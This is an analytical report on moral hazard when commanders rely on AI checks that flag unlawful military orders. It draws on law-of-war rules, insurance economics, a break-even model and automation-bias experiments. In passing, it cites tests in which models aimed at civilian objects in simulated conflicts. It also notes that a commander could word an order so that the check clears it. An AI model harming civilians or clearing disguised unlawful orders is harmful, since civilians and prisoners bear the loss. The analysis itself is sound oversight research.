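# Moral hazard when commanders rely on AI to flag unlawful orders

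## What a legality check is and what duty officers already have

A legality check is an AI function that assesses an order or a planned attack against the law and flags it if it looks unlawful. An unplanned public example followed the US Department of Defense's launch of GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The platform put Google's commercial chatbot, Gemini, on the work computers of almost the entire department. Within days, a screenshot on Reddit showed a user asking about a hypothetical commander who fires a missile at a suspected drug boat, then orders another missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The reply, quoted in Wilkins's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, called the second strike "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

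The evidence that this happened is a screenshot and an anonymous military source with access to the platform, who told Straight Arrow News they got a similar answer. The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth's Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes* relays the same account, and neither outlet reported confirmation from the department.

The question was a thinly disguised version of a real attack. On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat that they said was carrying drugs. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) discusses a Washington Post report that a second strike killed two people who had survived the first. If those facts are right, the law is clear. Steven Lepper, a retired major general, told PBS that if the video showed two survivors clinging to wreckage, an order to target them was without question unlawful. The department's Law of War Manual prohibits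 attacks on the shipwrecked and gives an order to fire on them as its example of a clearly illegal order. The chatbot therefore gave the standard answer to an easy question. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* similarly says that the drafters of these rules wanted the lowest-ranking soldier to be able to apply them.

The user gave the chatbot every relevant fact, including that there were survivors. Real orders seldom come with all of those facts. If the user had described an order to hit a damaged boat again without mentioning anyone on it, the legal question would have been different, and the chatbot would have had no way to check for survivors.

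Tests of language models point to the same gap. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado put 322 requests for help with violations of the law of armed conflict to eight models. Most refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused more than 98%. But in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), where models chose targets over several turns of a simulated conflict, every model tested aimed at civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Newer models may well do better at both tasks. Neither experiment measured how well a model can judge another person's order from whatever facts the order contains, which a legality check would have to do.

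GenAI.mil also had no formal role in command, and no strike waited for its answer. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found that staff used it mainly for paperwork, including emails, award packages, performance reviews and order writing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the whole department to treat AI as a "teammate", but the department had provided no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

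The informal route still matters because so many people use GenAI.mil. The platform had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The department has since added ChatGPT and Grok to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*. A legality check can arise without anyone deciding to field one. A staff officer might paste in a draft order, ask whether it is lawful, and do the same the next day.

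### Forms a check could take

The loosest form of legality check is a chatbot that staff consult. It works only when someone thinks to ask, its only information about the order is what that person types, and the person can reword the question and try again. In this report, a "clean result" means only that the check raised no flag; the order may still be unlawful.

A warning inside targeting software is more closely tied to the decision, because it appears unprompted on the screen where the officer approves the attack. The nearest known example is Athena AI, an Australian product described in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022). Its image classifier looks for signs of surrender or injury, for non-combatants, and for protected symbols such as those on medical vehicles. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object cannot lawfully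 be a target and shows a confidence level for the classification. The developers started with scenarios written by a former military legal officer and worked through them with lawyers, ethicists and human-factors specialists. This produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. They intended the human operator to keep full legal and ethical responsibility.

Athena checks what a camera can capture, so it covers less than a check on orders would. For example, an order to take no prisoners is criminal, but the image may contain no sign of it.

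The third form is a block inside the weapon, which would stop an attack instead of just flagging a concern. In an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Athena's co-founder Stephen Bornstein described a "wave-off" capability for cases such as a civilian entering the strike radius, but insisted that humans must authorise the attack. Grimal and Pollard go further in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, asking whether a future robot should refuse a human's order that appears manifestly unlawful. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Emelia Probasco and Minji Jang also imagined a drone at My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in 1968. They named it after Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who intervened to stop the killing, and asked whether it would be a tool, a coach or an enforcer.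 Blocking an attack raises its own problems, including what happens when the machine is wrong.

There is no public record of any armed force fielding a dedicated legality check on orders, though Athena comes closest. Athena AI's *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a company sheet, lists Australian Army headquarters and the army's combat engineers among its key customers, but this does not establish that troops use the product in operations. Bornstein says that Australia's defence science agency assessed it in an exercise with the controllers who direct air strikes, and that their decisions became faster and more lawful. This is the seller's account, and it includes no figures.

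Software that could display a legality warning is already in use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, during Operation Epic Fury in 2026. Adding a legality check to such a platform would take much less work than building a new platform.

### The duty officers already have

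The people who would use a legality check already have to judge orders for themselves. Military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and to refuse plainly criminal ones. American military law presumes that an order concerning military duty is lawful, so a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. The presumption does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

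The standard American test comes from the court martial of Lieutenant William Calley, who was convicted of murdering at least 22 civilians at My Lai. He argued in his defence that he had followed his captain's orders. The military judge instructed the panel that obedience excuses a soldier who carries out an unlawful order unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances. On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this was too demanding and that the test should be what a person of the "commonest understanding" would recognise. In *United States v. Calley* (1973), the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction. According to the lead opinion, even the least intelligent soldier in the army must be presumed to know that he may not kill unresisting civilians and infants. The chief judge dissented and would have adopted the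 "commonest understanding" test.

An order that fails the ordinary-sense test is a manifestly unlawful order: one so plainly illegal that obeying it is no excuse. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, uses the same idea in Article 33. The United States is not a party to the treaty, though most of its allies are. Under Article 33 a person who commits a crime on a superior's orders remains responsible unless all of the following are true:

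- the person had a legal obligation to obey the order;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters for war crimes.

Many unlawful orders are not manifestly unlawful. A strike may be illegal because the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, and a junior officer who sees only part of the intelligence may have no way of telling. The law largely excuses that officer. A good legality check would be most useful in such cases, because a person of ordinary sense should need no help recognizing a manifestly unlawful order. However, both tests withdraw the excuse from an officer who actually knew the order was unlawful. A machine's flag gives the officer a reason for doubt they would otherwise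 have lacked, even though it does not amount to knowledge, and a prosecutor will ask what the officer did about it.

Officers also give orders, and a commander who orders a crime is liable for ordering it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute adds command responsibility for crimes that subordinates commit. A military commander is liable for the crimes of forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. "Should have known" is the demanding part because it covers commanders who did not look. None of this wording addresses AI. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development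 site, criticizes Australian doctrine for still not specifying what standard a soldier must meet when a targeting recommendation comes from an AI.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directives require qualified legal advisers, and federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with their independent advice to senior commanders. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) sets out these rules and gives an example of how the system should work. In 2017 General John Hyten, then in charge of the American nuclear arsenal, was asked about an illegal order to launch. He said he would tell the president it was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and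 they would work out options.

Hyten had lawyers on his staff and presumably had time to consult them. Lawyers and time are both scarce further down the chain of command. In the 2026 article *Empowering Army Leaders*, Smith, a US Army lawyer, notes that brigades rarely include their legal adviser in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting. The adviser is more often in the main command post or in the rear. Smith expects that in a large war, radio contact with the lawyer could give away a unit's position. He proposes training officers to apply the law without a lawyer present. Others might propose software to fill the same gap.

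The gap may also widen for political reasons. The *Just Security* essay, openly critical of the current administration, points out that Hegseth replaced the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force and has called military lawyers potential "roadblocks". A legality check can supplement an independent lawyer, but where the lawyer is absent or has lost influence, it may be the only review an order gets. Much more then depends on how officers treat a clean result.

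### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone or something else appears to carry part of the risk or blame. The term comes from insurance, where a driver whose policy covers theft has less reason to lock the car. The insurer takes on part of the driver's loss, but under the rules above, a clean result from a legality check leaves an officer who obeys or gives an unlawful order just as liable as before, unless a court or an inquiry decides otherwise. The officer may still feel covered, or act as if they were.

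People who raise moral hazard about legality checks usually have one of three worries in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

An officer who used to read every order for legal problems starts to skim, because the software has already checked it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that AI decision support can degrade the human judgment on which compliance with the law depends. The typical failure is an omission error, in which the aid raises no alert and the person misses the problem as a result. The officer may act in good faith, accept full responsibility and go to prison, without anyone shifting blame or claiming that the act was lawful, but the unlawful order has still been carried out.

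**Blame can move elsewhere** when something goes wrong, and the system's designers, its buyers and the machine itself are all convenient candidates for the officer. One question DefenseScoop heard from troops about GenAI.mil was who would be to blame if the AI introduced an error, nobody caught it, and someone died. Blame can shift even when the officer was careful, and it can also shift in the officer's own mind. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe "moral buffering", a tendency to defer to a system because doing so spreads the guilt if things go badly. They point out that this danger would remain even if the technology never made a mistake, so a more accurate check would not remove it.

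A legality check can provide cover for unlawful acts that it missed. A commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack can describe it in whatever terms get the check to clear it, then present the result as evidence that the attack was lawful. This commander may be taking great care, and is claiming that there is nothing to be blamed for rather than shifting blame to someone else. An honest officer can also receive cover if the check clears an illegal order and investigators later treat the result as conclusive.

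These worries often occur together, since an officer who skims because of the check may well point to it at the inquiry. But dealing with one does not by itself deal with the others. A regulation stating that the commander remains fully responsible is a sensible answer to blame-shifting, but it will do little to make a tired officer read the next order carefully at three in the morning, after four hundred clean results in a row.

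## Calculating when a check lets more unlawful orders through

A legality check may leave the force better off even if it leads officers to skim orders, because it also catches unlawful orders they would have missed. Whether more unlawful orders get through depends on how much less carefully officers read and how good the check is. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades in insurance and road safety, and simple algebra shows when the harm from skimming outweighs the benefit of the check.

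### Insurance and hidden care

The modern economics of moral hazard grew out of health insurance. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* recounts that Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why the market did not offer complete cover for medical costs. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete cover may not be the best outcome, because insured people seek more treatment when other policyholders share the bill. Pauly called this "rational economic behavior" rather than "moral perfidy", and Arrow accepted the point. Similarly, an officer who reads an order less carefully because the AI did not flag it need not be lazy or corrupt. The term "moral hazard" still sounds like an accusation, though, and *The morals of moral hazard* (2017) argues that it builds value judgments into the theory.

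Pauly's patients spend more once they are ill. With a legality check, the danger is that people take less care to prevent the loss in the first place, like a driver who leaves the car unlocked. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced this problem to hidden action. An insurer cannot see how carefully people drive, so it cannot write care into the contract. Holmstrom showed that the best accident policy includes a deductible, which makes drivers pay the first part of any loss. He also proved that any extra information about what the person did, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. Armies face a similar problem because the record shows that an officer approved an order but not whether the officer read it properly. Holmstrom's result suggests that even rough evidence about the reading would be useful.

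A legality check resembles insurance if officers believe that a clean result will protect them from blame. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, say that moral hazard occurs whenever insurance, "explicit or implicit", changes the probability of the event it covers. Bail decisions may be an example. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Albright in which lenient recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the information about risk was the same, and describes this as consistent with "reputational cover". Presumably a judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if the defendant reoffends.

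The analogy doesn't hold for who bears the loss. An insurer compensates someone for a loss and can raise the premium after a claim, but a legality check compensates nobody. Careless drivers also risk their own lives, which limits how careless they become. When an unlawful order goes through, most of the harm falls on civilians or prisoners, who had no say in whether the force used a check. The officer faces guilt and perhaps punishment.

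Officers may also cut back on care without feeling any safer from blame, simply because reading takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either work out a case or accept an AI's answer. P_H is the person's chance of being right and P_AI is the AI's. Effort costs λ, a correct decision earns γ and a wrong one costs β. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

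Suppose avoiding the effort of judging an order is worth 1 unit to an officer, and a right decision is worth 20 units more than a wrong one. An officer who would be right 95% of the time with that effort would accept the answer of an AI that is right only 90% of the time. A heavier penalty for mistakes narrows the gap in accuracy that the officer will tolerate, but it will have little effect if officers never expect to face it.

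More accurate AI makes it harder to motivate the people working with it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The proof generalises a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. One implication of their work, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, is that an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Armies do not pay officers per unlawful order caught, but the same problem affects any reward or punishment based on results, because an officer who skims will usually get the same results as one who reads.

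### How often people offset a safety gain

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman's data suggested that drivers had offset almost all of this gain by driving more dangerously, so that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and it can happen without insurance because the protection itself changes what people do.

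Most later work on seat belts found less offsetting than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved fewer lives than the government estimated, but it found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in the main estimates, though they did in a few alternative versions.

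Airbags and antilock brakes look worse. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. (A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the effect was zero.)

The estimated benefit of a safeguard also depends heavily on how it is measured. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) points out that estimates from crash tests and accident reports show seat belts cutting deaths by 40–60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. Offsetting explains at most part of the gap, because cautious drivers are also more likely to wear belts, and accident reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash. Running a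 legality check on a file of sample orders is like a crash test, and could also overstate the benefit, because it leaves out how officers will respond to the check.

Outside driving, the evidence for offsetting is weaker still. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) looked at the latest systematic reviews of helmets, HPV vaccination, circumcision to prevent HIV, and preventive HIV drugs. None of the reviews showed that the measure made people take more risks overall. They accept that partial offsetting may occur under some conditions, and say that driving remains contested.

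A complete offset therefore seems uncommon. But seat belts and helmets are an imperfect guide, because they do none of the wearer's driving or riding. A legality check does part of the officer's job, so the officer can leave that part undone.

Professional tennis is a closer comparison. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge line calls using the Hawk-Eye camera system. Almog and colleagues compared officials' initial calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 matches with it. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that review made officials less careful.

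When calls could be reviewed, officials judging balls within 20 mm of the line wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often. They may have been avoiding mistaken "out" calls because these stop play, and reversing one can force the umpire into a contentious ruling on who deserves the point. However, the tournaments did not adopt review at random, and the shift is less certain when the comparison covers only events that appear both with and without review.

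Line judges have reasons to stay alert that officers may lack. They make their call before seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, and the whole stadium sees their mistakes. An officer who sees a clean result before reading the order has neither reason. The tennis evidence is therefore more reassuring about a check that runs after the officer has decided.

### The break-even point

Four quantities are enough for a basic model:

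- U is the number of unlawful orders that a force issues in some period.
- h0 is the unaided detection rate, the share of those orders that officers catch when there is no check.
- a is the share of unlawful orders that the check flags.
- h1 is the share of unflagged unlawful orders that officers still catch.

Assume for now that officers stop every flagged order. Without the check, U(1 − h0) unlawful orders pass. With it, U(1 − a) escape the software and officers catch some of those, so U(1 − a)(1 − h1) pass. The check does harm when U(1 − a)(1 − h1) is greater than U(1 − h0). U cancels out, which leaves:

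h1 < (h0 − a)/(1 − a)

As an illustration, suppose a force issues 1,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and its officers catch 60% of the unlawful ones unaided, so four pass. The force then adds a check that flags half of all unlawful orders. If officers read the unflagged orders as carefully as before, they catch three of the remaining five unlawful ones and two pass. If they relax and catch only one of the five, four pass, the same number as without the check. If their catch rate on unflagged unlawful orders (h1) falls below 0.2, more unlawful orders pass than without the check.

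| Illustrative case | Unlawful orders (U) | Share flagged (a) | Share of the rest that officers catch | Unlawful orders that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | none | 0.6 | 4 |
| Check, same care | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Check, break-even | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Check, officers stop looking | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Better check, officers stop looking | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Better check, more unlawful orders | 15 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.5 |

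U cancels out if the check does not change how many unlawful orders a force issues, so the force can find its break-even point without knowing that number. It does need to know h0 and h1, which it would have to measure in exercises.

The officers in this example would have to lose two-thirds of their detection rate before the check did harm. For more careful officers, a smaller drop is enough. If they catch 90% of unlawful orders unaided and the check still flags half, the break-even value of h1 is 0.8, so a fall from 90% to 80% cancels the check's benefit. A mediocre check is therefore most likely to do harm in a unit that already reads its orders well.

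Officers who knew that a check caught only half of unlawful orders might keep reading the orders themselves. But their care depends on how good they believe the check is, so the most unlawful orders get through when the check is weak and officers believe it is strong.

If the check flags at least as large a share of unlawful orders as officers caught unaided (a ≥ h0), the break-even value is zero or negative. Officers' catch rate cannot fall below zero, so lost care alone cannot let more unlawful orders through than having no check would. With a check that flags 70%, only three of the ten unlawful orders pass even if officers read nothing.

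Three is still more than the two that got through when careful officers used the weaker check. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, describes a model with the same pattern, in which better AI can make the combined result worse because people have less reason to stay attentive. Here that would be a reason to keep officers careful rather than to buy a worse check, since the weaker one lets five orders through if officers stop looking anyway.

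A strong check can still do harm if commanders issue more unlawful orders because of it. Staff might draft less carefully because they expect the software to catch any legal problem. The force might also speed up, as Winston and colleagues thought drivers with airbags had done. If it issues 1,500 orders in the time it used to take for 1,000, and 1% are still unlawful, U rises from 10 to 15. If a = 0.7 and officers no longer look, an average of 4.5 unlawful orders pass, compared with 4 before the force had a check. The rate per 1,000 orders has fallen from 4 to 3, but there are more unlawful attacks. If officers had kept their original care, only 1.8 would have passed, and the check would have done harm only if U exceeded 33.

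The model also treats every unlawful order as equally bad, an assumption that can change the result. When Almog and colleagues treated all remaining line-call errors as equally bad, the change in officials' behaviour justified spending about 32% more on review than if that change were ignored. When they treated a mistaken "in" call as more than roughly four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the change made review less valuable. Similarly, a legality check that stopped several minor breaches but led officers to miss one order to kill prisoners would appear beneficial in the table even though it did more harm than good.

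### What a clean result implies

False alarms complete the picture. Suppose the check flags half of the 10 unlawful orders and also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 lawful ones. The 1,000 orders then divide as follows:

| Illustrative case | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lawful | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 54.5 | 945.5 | 1,000 |

A clean result lowers the chance that an order is unlawful from 1% to 5 in 945.5, or about 0.5%. That reduction is useful, but it does not come close to showing that the order is lawful. Four hundred clean results would include two unlawful orders on average, and the officer might never find out about either.

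The same figures show why officers might stop reading. Without a check, officers who catch 60% of unlawful orders find one in every 167 orders they read. Reading just as carefully, they find one in about 315 among orders the check doesn't flag. If the check flagged 90% of unlawful orders, they would find one in nearly 1,600. Each order still takes as long to read, so officers spend more time for each unlawful order they find.

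Most flags are false alarms. Only 5 of the 54.5 flagged orders are unlawful, or about one in eleven. If just one order in 1,000 were unlawful, about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% in the original example would make about one flag in three correct, but it would barely change what a clean result means, because that depends mostly on how many unlawful orders the check misses.

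False alarms also do harm that the break-even formula leaves out. Stopping every flagged order would stop about 50 lawful orders in every 1,000, and in combat a delay can lead to deaths.

### Shared misses and overridden flags

Officers may well find the orders the check missed harder to spot than the rest, though the "same care" case in the first table assumes they don't. Suppose six of the ten unlawful orders are easy to spot and four are hard, and that officers catch all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Their unaided detection rate is 0.6, as before. If the check flags five of the easy orders, it leaves one easy and four hard. Officers who are as careful as before catch the easy one and miss the other four. Four orders would also have passed without the check, so it has prevented nothing, and any loss of care would make it harmful.

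If the check instead flags the four hard orders and one easy one, the same officers catch the other five and none get through. Both checks flag half of all unlawful orders, so a buyer cannot choose between them if the developer reports only that figure.

The check and the officer are likely to miss the same unlawful orders when they work from the same text, such as a boat-strike order that doesn't mention the survivors. A check with its own source of information, such as the drone's camera feed, is more likely to catch what the officer cannot.

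Overridden flags weaken the check in a different way. When ten flags in eleven are wrong, officers will get used to dismissing them, and will sometimes dismiss a correct one. Let o be the share of correct flags that officers override. The check then stops only a(1 − o) of the unlawful orders, and the condition for harm becomes:

h1 < (h0 − a(1 − o))/(1 − a)

In the original example, with a = 0.5 and officers as careful as before, the check does harm once they override more than 40% of correct flags. If they have become less careful and catch only 40% of the unflagged unlawful orders, it does harm once they override more than 20% of correct flags.

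Overrides can also remove the protection that a strong check gives when officers become less careful. If a check flags 70% of unlawful orders but officers override one in five of its correct flags, it stops only 56%, less than the 60% that officers caught unaided. If officers also stop reading the orders it doesn't flag, 4.4 of the 10 unlawful orders pass, compared with 4 when there was no check.

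## Finding out whether officers stop checking for themselves

Whether a legality check does harm depends heavily on h1, the share of unflagged unlawful orders that officers still catch. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Most of that research is on aviation and industrial control rooms, with less on medicine and very little on armed forces.

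### How the alert replaces the search

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using an aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people stop looking for problems and wait for an alert. A staff officer might normally read a strike order to find out who is at the target, how good the intelligence is and how many civilians are nearby. Once software flags unlawful orders, the officer may check only for a flag, see none, and move on to the next task.

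Skitka gave several reasons for this in an interview with Aviation Today (2000). People take mental shortcuts, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. They also make less effort on a shared task, and this can happen when the other team member is a computer. Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when each person sharing a task feels less obliged to act.

Laziness is only part of the reason people make errors when they use alerting systems. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because these errors have several causes, and the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address all of them. In experiments, some people look at all the information they need and still make the mistake, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". An officer could likewise read every word of an order without considering whether it was a crime.

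People are less likely to notice an aid's failures when it is usually reliable. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reliable aid doesn't necessarily cause more errors in total, because it fails less often.

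Officers make an omission error when they miss an unlawful order because the check didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the check's wrong advice, such as by refusing or delaying a lawful order that it wrongly flagged. Warning software that finds nothing would stay silent, but a chatbot may reply that an unlawful order is lawful. An officer who then goes ahead has missed an unlawful order by following wrong advice, so the error fits both definitions.

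### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on omission errors in 1999. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and had to press buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

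The aid announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Since both groups faced the same events, general inattention cannot explain the difference.

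On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 65% of the time.

They failed to watch the gauges even though they expected the aid to miss some events. On average, they estimated that it caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Officers could likewise stop checking orders for themselves, even if they know that a clean result doesn't prove an order lawful.

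However, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was correct on 88 of the events, and its help on those outweighed the extra errors on the other 12. Under the break-even formula, a legality check could have the same result.

Skitka's group then ran a version with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second person watching the instruments did not reduce omission errors. Neither did explaining automation bias to the students beforehand, although that did reduce commission errors. If the same is true of officers, a headquarters cannot assume that two people reading an order will catch what the software misses.

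Professional pilots can make these mistakes too. In simulated flights, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today, the same pilots later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So if officers say in a survey that they would never rely on a clean result, their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

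### Prescribing alerts

Hospital software that checks prescriptions resembles AI that flags unlawful orders more closely than cockpit automation does. A doctor enters an instruction, and the software compares it with a set of rules and warns the doctor if it looks dangerous. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine cases from a list that always included one medicine dangerous for that patient.

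In three of the cases, the students had no alerts. In another three, the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

| Prescribing cases | Students who missed the dangerous medicine |
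|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% |
| Software flagged the dangerous medicine | 8% |
| Software missed it and flagged a safe one | 78% |

Students caught 51% of dangerous medicines when they had no alerts, but 22% when they had alerts and the software missed the danger. When the software wrongly flagged a safe medicine, students failed to prescribe it in 64% of cases.

These results give every quantity in the break-even formula except a, the share of problems the software flags. The unaided detection rate (h0) is 0.51, the catch rate on unflagged problems (h1) is 0.22, and students overrode 8% of correct flags (o). With those values, the alerts would do more harm than good if they flagged less than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions. Above that, patients would be safer with the alerts, even though students would catch less than half as many of the unflagged problems as they would unaided.

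The threshold for a legality check could be quite different. Whenever the software here missed a dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alarm in the same case, and students who had just dealt with the alarm may have thought they had found the problem. A check that flags nothing creates no such distraction. The calculation also assumes that students would be equally careless whatever share of problems the software flagged. Few of the students had any training in electronic prescribing.

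Lyell and colleagues found no significant difference in students' automation bias between short cases with three medicines and long ones with eight, or when the students were interrupted. Officers in a quiet headquarters with time to read may therefore still be prone to automation bias, although many researchers believe it arises only when people are doing several tasks at once.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

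The most direct military evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification test. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds each.

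In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The pattern suggests that a little familiarity can make people more deferential, although changing an answer is not always a mistake. Many users of GenAI.mil, who have had access to chatbots but little training, may be in that middle group.

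In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

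The researchers recorded cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is right. The cadets' figure is probably misleading. The AI's advice was correct in about half of their 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It seems more likely that in many of these rounds the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

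Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and largely before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public. They knew more about AI too, but in the combined sample, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

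The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that future officers don't simply do what an AI tells them. But we can learn little from it about whether they would miss an unlawful order when the AI flags nothing. The test could not measure omission errors, because participants always identified the aircraft before seeing any advice and could not revise their answer when they received none. The test also had no rounds in which the AI failed to give a warning it should have given.

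Answering first probably also helped the cadets because it gave them a judgment of their own to defend, and it may help tennis line judges for the same reason.

Recognising an aircraft is also very different from recognising an unlawful order. The cadets had a guide to three visible features, and each aircraft had a right answer, but an officer has no comparable guide for judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The survey took about 12 minutes, which is too short to show whether officers stop checking after weeks in which the AI flags nothing.

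Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey said that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but in only 4.6% when it said that testing was still under way. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but if a force or supplier exaggerates how well it has tested a legality check, officers may rely on it more than they should.

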